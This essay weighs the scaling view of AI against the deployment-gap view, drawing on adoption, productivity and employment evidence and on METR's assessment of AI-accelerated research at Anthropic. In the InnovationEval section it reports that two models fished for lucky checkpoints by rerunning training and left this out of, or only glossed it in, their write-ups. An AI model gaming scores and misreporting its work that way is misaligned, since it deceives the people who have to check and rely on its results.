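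The best evidence on workers comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. All worked in 11 occupations where chatbots should be most useful, such as accounting, software development and teaching. Where the employer did not promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had tried one at work, but only 7% used one every day. Where the employer encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and trained people, 93% had tried one and 28% used one daily. Even in those workplaces, only 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Use has surely grown since then, but the gap between trying a tool and relying on it is probably still large.

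Revenue is another rough guide to how intensively people use AI, because they rarely pay much for something they barely use. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier, although the company says it is growing rapidly. That is about $42 a year for each weekly user, and some of it comes from businesses that build OpenAI's models into their own products. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, counts the full value of sales through partners. On that basis, OpenAI's figure in September was about $70 billion.

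These are large sums for such young companies, but $100 billion is only about 0.2% of the more than $50 trillion that employers worldwide pay people each year. Revenue understates AI's value to its users, who may gain far more than they pay, but it suggests that AI is doing only a very small share of the world's paid work.

### Changes in how people work

By late 2024, most Danish employers in the 11 occupations had introduced a chatbot initiative. Chatbots had created new tasks for about 17% of users at those workplaces, such as checking chatbot output or writing rules for chatbot use, compared with 8% of users whose employer had no initiative. Of the users who saved time, 85% spent it on other tasks in the same job. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore found many adjustments to individual jobs, which are much smaller changes than redesigning a whole firm around AI.

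Evidence from 2026 on larger changes is mostly anecdotal. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) describes a private dinner at which one human-resources executive complained of inheriting a $10 million AI bill without a clear account of what the company had gained. Others said they might have to redesign entire workflows. A workplace consultant told Peck that AI had made it faster to write code but not to decide what to do with it. Some banks were holding back because they feared hackers, or an AI agent buying something a customer didn't want. Several of these people sell advice on reorganising companies, so they have an interest in finding the problem widespread. But Anthropic, which has the opposite interest, also listed "natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth when it applied to sell shares to the public.

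The Danish pattern fits the early part of the productivity J-curve, but it would look much the same if the new ways of working never raised productivity.

### Productivity

AI has made some workers more productive. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant in stages. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and less experienced agents gained the most. This is good evidence of a gain in one routine job at one company, but not evidence that the company sold more or that other jobs would benefit as much.

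The effects across whole firms have been small. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three. Peck notes that AI is not yet clearly visible in American productivity statistics. A 1.4% gain over three years would be hard to see there, because it adds less than half a percentage point a year and annual productivity growth often moves by more than that for other reasons.

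Peck also quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who says AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to large American companies outside technology. Slok cites flat revenue per worker and profit margins at S&P 500 companies other than the seven biggest technology firms. This evidence is too crude to prove his claim, because many things affect both figures and AI could be offsetting a decline. Still, if AI had brought large gains to most of these companies, the figures would probably have risen.

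### METR's trials with programmers

Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI, yet researchers have struggled to measure how much it helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

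The trial covered a few experts working on code they knew very well, using AI tools that newer ones soon surpassed, so it did not show that AI slows programmers in general. Its more lasting result is that the developers misjudged their own speed even after they had finished. This is a reason to distrust every survey that asks people how much time AI saves them, including the Danish one.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In the raw figures, AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero (METR, 2026). In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they don't trust these results because of which developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Many developers now refused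 to do half their work without AI, particularly as METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

This kind of selection can hide much of the benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them but doesn't help with the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks where AI helps, the measured saving falls to 17%. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason. It also thinks AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but can't tell by how much.

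METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, avoided the problem by giving everyone the same task, which was to speed up a program for training a model. Participants had eight hours and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure the full benefit. But if people with Opus 4.6 are at least as fast as people without AI, then people with Fable 5 are at least 1.8 times as fast as people without AI on this task. Better models do seem to help more, though one would expect the largest gains on tasks like this, with a score that anyone can check.

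### Employment

In two surveys, the Census Bureau asked firms whether AI had changed their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that in the second, from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% saw no change. These answers are noisy: in the first survey, two years earlier, 5.4% of firms reported an effect, although only about 5% said they used AI. Either the question about use missed some firms that used AI, or some managers were guessing. Managers may also not count a job they never advertised as an effect of AI.

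*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for such missing jobs in the records of the payroll company ADP. It followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

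Several details point to AI as a cause. Firms mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. The gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. Other details weaken the case. Some of the gap appeared before ChatGPT, and it shrinks when the researchers allow for education. It is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators, not an estimate of what AI caused.

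Humlum and Vestergaard used a design that is better at identifying cause and effect. They linked their survey to Danish government records and compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after chatbots arrived. By December 2024, chatbots had made no detectable difference to earnings or recorded hours, and they could rule out average effects above 2%. They found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations as in the United States, but firms that had adopted chatbots didn't account for it.

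This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, but the study can miss AI's effects on firms that haven't adopted it. If a bank without a chatbot hires no juniors this year because it expects AI to do their work next year, the study counts it as a non-adopter, and its decision makes AI look less harmful. The same happens if a firm with AI takes customers from one without it. The Danish records also end before AI agents could do much, so the study can't show whether AI explains the widening American gap since 2025.

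*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises the broadest claim, which comes from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the report, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% lower than usual, while it barely changed elsewhere.

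A comparison with an old trend can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. AI can hardly have started the decline, because only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in September 2023, five months after the decline began. It may have contributed to the later part of the shortfall.

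The evidence indicates that young people are finding it harder to get jobs that AI can partly do, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause. No study has found job losses across the whole economy that are attributable to AI.

### Comparison with computers and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, found that about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The internet had reached about 20% after two years of mass use, and personal computers about 20% after three. The lead was smaller at work, where 41% of American workers used generative AI in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out, compared with about a quarter who used a computer in 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC. The lead over the PC alone is somewhat larger, since the 1984 figure includes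 terminals connected to mainframes.

Part of the difference is cost. A family in 1981 had to spend thousands of dollars on a machine, whereas a chatbot is free to try. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the technology scholar leevinsel (2026) calls the pattern so far "totally normal", with early adopters showing what is possible and others copying what proves useful. That seems a fair description of how people take up AI, but not of how quickly they try it.

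Output is harder to compare because computers took so long to affect it. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, about 14 years after the IBM PC. The internet began to spread widely at the same time, so its delay can't be measured separately. Four years after ChatGPT, AI has had no clear effect on productivity. That doesn't put it behind computers at the same age, but its faster spread hasn't yet led to an equally fast economic effect.

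### Waymo's driverless cars

AI can now drive well in many places but still does very little of the driving. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that its cars now provide more than half a million rides a week. Waymo analysed over 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. The company did this analysis itself, but the difference is so large that a moderate bias in the comparison wouldn't remove it. Those miles total less than a ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year.

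On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways. Several cars had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, but it suspended driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, while city rides continued. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* reports that the company had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one for a problem it couldn't yet fix.

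The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety limits the speed of adoption. Waymo's good average safety record didn't protect it, because regulators were reacting to a kind of mistake that few human drivers would make. The case also shows that slow deployment is hard to separate from incomplete capability. Waymo needed about 11 of the 17 years since 2009 before it could offer the public driverless rides. The freeway ban is also partly a capability problem, since the cars failed to recognise a closed road. But in the cities where the cars already drive well, offering more rides still requires more cars, depots and permits, and a better model would not remove the delays in getting them.

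### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Medical diagnosis is at an earlier stage. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* that month. The study tested MAI-DxO, an AI system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and then names the disease. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

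The second comparison matters more for ordinary care, because journals publish cases that are unusual, and a general physician would send many of those patients to a specialist. Even the emergency cases leave out much of a doctor's work. Real patients forget symptoms, describe them badly or refuse tests, and doctors also have to decide when someone needs no treatment.

The published results come from simulations, so they can't show whether patients would do better if hospitals used the system. When Microsoft presented an earlier version in 2025, it said that safe deployment would require evidence from real clinics and suitable regulation. Even so, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used some form of AI in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied, slightly above the average for all firms. Nursing and residential homes used it at about half the rate of doctors'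 offices and other outpatient services. These figures don't distinguish between clinics that use AI to write up notes and those that use it to diagnose.

The deployment gap for MAI-DxO has barely begun, so nobody yet knows how long it will be. A hospital trial could measure diagnostic accuracy within months, but effects on survival might take years to appear. Even a system that finds the right disease twice as often as a doctor can improve health only in cases where a wrong or late diagnosis would otherwise harm the patient.

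## Automated AI research as a way around slow deployment

An AI developer can hand its own research over to AI as soon as a model is good enough, whereas a hospital may take years to hand over work. If AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems speed it up again, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Capability could then rise greatly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changed little. In July 2026 Narayanan said that his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement invalidates it.

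### Why AI developers can move first

AI developers face few of the barriers that slow AI adoption elsewhere. Much of what their staff know is already in code, logs and internal messages that a model can read. A failed experiment wastes computing time but rarely hurts anyone, and a small training run gives a result within hours or days.

Even if AI companies automate their research, they still depend on the outside economy for money and chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and customers or investors have to cover that. Slow adoption elsewhere could therefore slow the research too, though only once investors were no longer willing to make up for the missing revenue.

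Faster research could make human-level capability arrive much sooner. If it is ten years away at the old rate of progress, it would be five years away at twice that rate. If the rate also kept doubling each year, to four times the old rate in the second year and eight times in the third, it would be two and a half years away.

Automated AI research supports the forecast that capable AI will come soon, but weakens the claim that scaling alone will produce it. If progress speeds up because researchers, human or artificial, find better methods faster, the extra progress comes from those methods. Some of them may be new basic ideas, which the third premise of the scaling view rules out. By the test given earlier, such an idea would count as scaling only if the model itself supplied it. Anyone who expects human-level AI by 2028 because of automated research is relying on algorithmic progress at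 least as much as on size.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for the 11 weeks ending October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could turn down requests, and METR did not have unrestricted access to its systems or unreleased models.

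The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
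| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The main estimate means Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure drops to 1.4 when the estimate includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so the comparison would understate its progress.

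METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks causes other than AI also contributed in late 2025, though not faster growth in training compute. It had no decisive evidence on AI's share, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

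Outsiders can't check the guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its conclusions depended on them. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

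Anthropic's own account had been more cautious. The company said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

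Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met if capabilities are improving, or will soon improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In the registration document for its share sale, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this condition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

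### Other explanations for the speed-up

Anthropic may have sped up because it was catching up with OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up in Epoch's index, described earlier, came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores showed a speed-up of about the same size only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were still poor in 2024, so Anthropic's might be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

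This is a serious alternative, and it fits METR's own view that other causes mattered in late 2025. But it doesn't explain why METR, having seen the hidden evidence, thinks AI is the main cause now. A late switch to better training should change the pace of progress once, while recursive self-improvement should keep accelerating it. One year of scores is too little to show which is happening.

A single large model may account for another part of the rise. *Claude Mythos Preview* scored far above Anthropic's earlier models, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it may have been trained with more compute than the trend would predict. If so, progress could return to a slower pace with later models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the points quite well. That slope is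 still a substantial acceleration, and METR's chart is evidence against a jump alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a jump with no later change in pace, but says the unreleased internal models rule that out.

METR also mentions that Anthropic may have fitted its models too closely to the tests. The index covers only work with clear answers, so a doubled rate of improvement on it doesn't mean judgement is improving twice as fast, or at all.

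### The laboratories' figures on their own use of AI

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise once Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

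Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. A simple calculation shows how output could double. If coding takes a third of a researcher's time, and each 1% increase in code adds a third of 1% to total output, then eight times the code multiplies output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. If both fractions are a half instead, output rises 2.8-fold.

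Later figures give more reason to distrust code output as a measure of research speed. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. That is more than a fivefold rise in one quarter, and METR's public estimates give no sign that research sped up nearly as much. Now that writing code takes almost no effort, engineers presumably write a lot of it they would not have bothered with before.

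In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends the trend and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data can't support much confidence in this projection, especially since the work that people still lead may be the hardest to hand over.

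OpenAI's agents did far better at checking training runs than at complex coding for inference, according to the company's November figures described earlier.

Staff surveys are the weakest evidence. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October, some employees estimated speed-ups as high as twelvefold. METR gave these answers little weight because people had hardly thought about them. In May, it had been just as doubtful about a survey that seemed to support the opposite conclusion, which Anthropic had used to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) agreed about the risk but objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's decision to count a missing answer as a "no". The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so employees' estimates could be wrong in either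 direction.

### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI really has doubled the rate of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Progress comes from training compute and better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. At the growth rates given earlier, compute rises fivefold a year and methods become tenfold more efficient, so effective compute rises fiftyfold. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, which is a 50 × 50 = 2,500-fold rise. Compute still supplies a factor of five, so methods have to supply a factor of 500, which is 2.7 times as large as a tenfold gain on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's estimate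 of this ratio is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, including about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each:

R = √(L × K)

Here R is the rate of discovery, L is research labour and K is compute for experiments. If K follows its previous trend, increasing R by a factor of two to three requires increasing L by a factor of four to nine.

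Cotra then accounts for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Faster research uses them up faster, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at the doubled rate. She estimates a speed-up of perhaps tenfold today, but stresses that much higher or lower figures are plausible. A tenfold speed-up means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is more than they would gain from nine assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

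The estimate is very sensitive to its starting value. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the methods need to improve only about 1.7 times as fast, and labour needs to be about 2.8 times as productive. Cotra notes that the tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold speed-up in the staff polls, but the polls are weak support because METR had little trust in them.

### Tests of independent research

Models do far worse when asked to carry out a whole project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people devised. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Epoch chose models that had not been trained on the SDPO paper, cut them off from the internet, gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time and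 asked for a new method that would beat a strong existing one.

Claude Fable 5 found nothing that helped. GPT-5.6 Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying older methods it knew about. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and left out the parts that broke the rules, the figure was 15%.

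Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. They noted in their reasoning that this would make the results look better than they were, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person would therefore have to check everything, which would take up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

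The models had trouble with more than coming up with ideas. The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without identifying it as such. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but abandoned the attempt after several bad experiments. Even when given the paper, Fable 5 fell short of the original result.

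InnovationEval has covered only one method so far, and a published method is one success among many failures. A typical human researcher with the same budget might not have matched SDPO either. Epoch thinks that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

Other tests had similar results. In CRUX, a July 2026 study of agents doing open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Reviewers also reject many human papers, but an automated research group would need at least some of its work to pass. In a November test by Epoch AI using real tasks from its own work, none of the six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

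Choosing what to work on may be harder still. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The scores are therefore weak evidence of which model is best, but they show no sign that this kind of judgement is improving.

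### How both sets of results can be right

METR measured how fast a company's researchers progress with AI's help, while Epoch measured what AI achieves without human researchers. A person can pick the idea, let agents write the code, run the experiments and watch for crashes, then decide whether the result is real. Research could speed up a lot this way, even if the agents would produce nothing useful by themselves. METR reports that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled even though AI had not yet independently carried out any major, high-impact model-training task.

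Much of the work that raises test scores doesn't require inventing new methods. Developers can improve models by cleaning data, building more practice environments, fixing bugs and making training code faster. Programs can check most of this work, so current models are well suited to it. New training methods like SDPO are only one source of progress, and possibly a small one in any given year.

The two groups also tested different systems. Anthropic's staff have models that outsiders don't, and they can use far more computing power on each problem. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates the difference at about 10,000 times. Newer models had overtaken Fable 5 by the time METR finished its visit, but the failures of newer models that already had information about SDPO suggest that Fable 5's age isn't the whole explanation.

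Research can speed up only so much while people still have to lead it. With the strict bottlenecks described earlier, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to do at least 90% of the work. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August. It can also do most of the work on projects that people lead, so these figures don't rule out a tenfold speed-up, but they make that estimate seem high. A smaller speed-up, combined with some late gains from reinforcement learning, would fit all the evidence better.

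### Compute for experiments and diminishing returns

AI can multiply research labour quickly, but not chips. If a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 large experiments a month, a thousand extra researchers will mostly wait to run theirs. In Cotra's formula, ten times the labour with the same compute raises the rate of discovery only 3.2-fold. The formula may overstate this gain, because it assumes labour can replace experiments without limit.

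Supporters of fast self-improvement answer that better researchers waste fewer runs because they can catch bugs before starting, stop hopeless experiments early and learn more from small models. That must be partly true, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest gains in efficiency appeared fully only at large scale. Tests on small models would have understated the transformer's advantage, for instance. Agents also use the same chips as the experiments, so a laboratory that runs more agents has less compute left for testing their ideas.

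Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on how fast discoveries get harder. Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research, the laboratory's chips stay the same, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes more work. The table gives the time in months for the first three doublings.

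| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Only labour matters | Labour and experiment compute matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12, 7.2, 4.3 | 12, 10.2, 8.6 |
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8 | 12, 12.7, 13.5 |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27 | 12, 25.5, 54 |

In the middle row, research accelerates if only labour matters and slows down if compute matters as much as labour. So two people can agree on how much harder ideas are getting to find and still disagree about whether to expect an explosion. In practice, developers keep buying chips, which speeds up every case in the table, but part of the progress then comes from ordinary scaling.

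Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. The redaction makes this the hardest of METR's findings to assess, since a shortage of experiment compute is something a company would want to hide from its rivals. However, the forecasters who doubted a speed-up have been too cautious so far. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026.

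### Failures at work and feedback from the world

Ramez Naam's comparison of published time horizons with the developers' internal figures is also an objection to fast self-improvement. Self-improvement requires models to work well inside AI companies, but Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. An automated laboratory would have to string thousands of such tasks together.

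Unreliable agents can still speed up research if their failures are easy to spot. When an agent tries to make a program run faster, a timer and a set of tests show at once whether it worked, so nine failures in ten may not matter. Claims about a new training method are much harder to check, particularly when the agent has searched for lucky results. Naam's figures are therefore stronger evidence against a laboratory that runs without people than against one where people work twice as fast.

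*The Goodhart Singularity* objects more fundamentally that general ability needs feedback from the world. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A laboratory that improves its models against its own tests may produce models that excel at those tests but are little better at running a business or treating patients. Fable 5's search for good checkpoints is a small example, since the score rose while the method remained useless.

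One reply is that an AI laboratory already gets real-world feedback. It runs real experiments, hundreds of millions of people use its models, and customers complain when something doesn't work. AI also made a great deal of progress in mathematics using proofs that a computer could check. But developers get customers' complaints only if customers use the models for serious work, so some deployment is still necessary. And some feedback, such as evidence of a drug's long-term effects, can't be sped up.

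The objection is strongest against the claim that self-improvement alone leads to systems that can do nearly everything. It is weaker against a narrower loop in which AI automates AI research, because that research has more built-in feedback than most work. A company could plausibly automate much of its research while its models stayed mediocre at jobs nobody had measured. If those models then learned new skills from far fewer examples, the remaining gaps might close quickly once people put them to work. Otherwise, the company would have to gather experience one industry at a time, only as fast as its customers moved.

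## Evidence that would tell the two views apart

Both sides can explain most of what had happened by the end of 2026. Models had improved quickly, as the scaling view predicts, and the wider economy had barely changed, as the deployment-gap view predicts. An observation helps decide between the views only if it is more likely under one than the other.

### A worked example

Suppose that by the end of 2029 half of American building firms let AI keep their books without anyone checking each entry. For illustration, say this has a 60% chance of happening if the scaling view is right and a 10% chance if the deployment-gap view is right. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second, which is 6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, is then

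odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A reader who started at even odds moves to 6 to 1, or an 86% probability for the scaling view. A sceptic who started at 20% (1 to 4) moves to 60% (6 to 4). If most firms still check every entry at the end of 2029, the ratio is 40% divided by 90%, or 0.44, and the first reader drops from 50% to 31%.

The example treats the two views as the only options, but someone may expect both early capability and a long deployment gap. It is therefore safer to consider separately what an observation implies about when AI can do the work and how long people take to hand it over. The bookkeeping result would be strong evidence of a short gap in bookkeeping, but weak evidence about whether AI can run a research programme.

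### Why benchmarks and revenue separate the views poorly

Suppose, again for illustration, that benchmark scores had a 95% chance of rising if the scaling view is right and an 85% chance if the deployment-gap view is right. The ratio is 1.12, so a rise would move the reader at even odds only to 53% confidence in the scaling view. Ten rising benchmarks are not much stronger evidence than one, because the same improvements in the same models raise most of them. Treating them as independent would wrongly move that reader to 75%. A stall would be more informative, because its ratio is 5% to 15%, or about 0.33, which would lower the reader's confidence in the scaling view from 50% to 25%.

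Defenders of both views say in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system could beat human experts on all the benchmarks in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Narayanan and Kapoor, who defend the deployment-gap view, think these benchmarks poorly measure what they are supposed to measure. A model could fix the software faults in a test better than any person and still be unable to replace a software engineer.

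Revenue growth also does little to distinguish the two views, because revenue can multiply for years from a small base whether AI is about to transform the economy or is following the path of the internet. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that the *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Revenue had exceeded one of the most aggressive forecasts available without any visible change in GDP.

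High enough revenue would tell the two views apart. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at $100 billion a year, about 0.2% of the world's wage bill. If it tripled every year, it would reach $5 trillion, a tenth of the wage bill, in about three and a half years. Customers would be unlikely to pay that much for a tool they used for an hour or two a week.

### A test for each premise

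The table lists tests for the five premises of the scaling view, including three tests for the last premise. The thresholds are round numbers between the two views' predictions, and people on either side might reasonably want to change them.

| Premise | Measurement | Scaling view | Deployment-gap view | Threshold | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Loss keeps falling | Gain from ten times the compute, methods held fixed | Steady | No firm prediction | Gain halves over two tenfold steps | Loss falling, but methods changed too |
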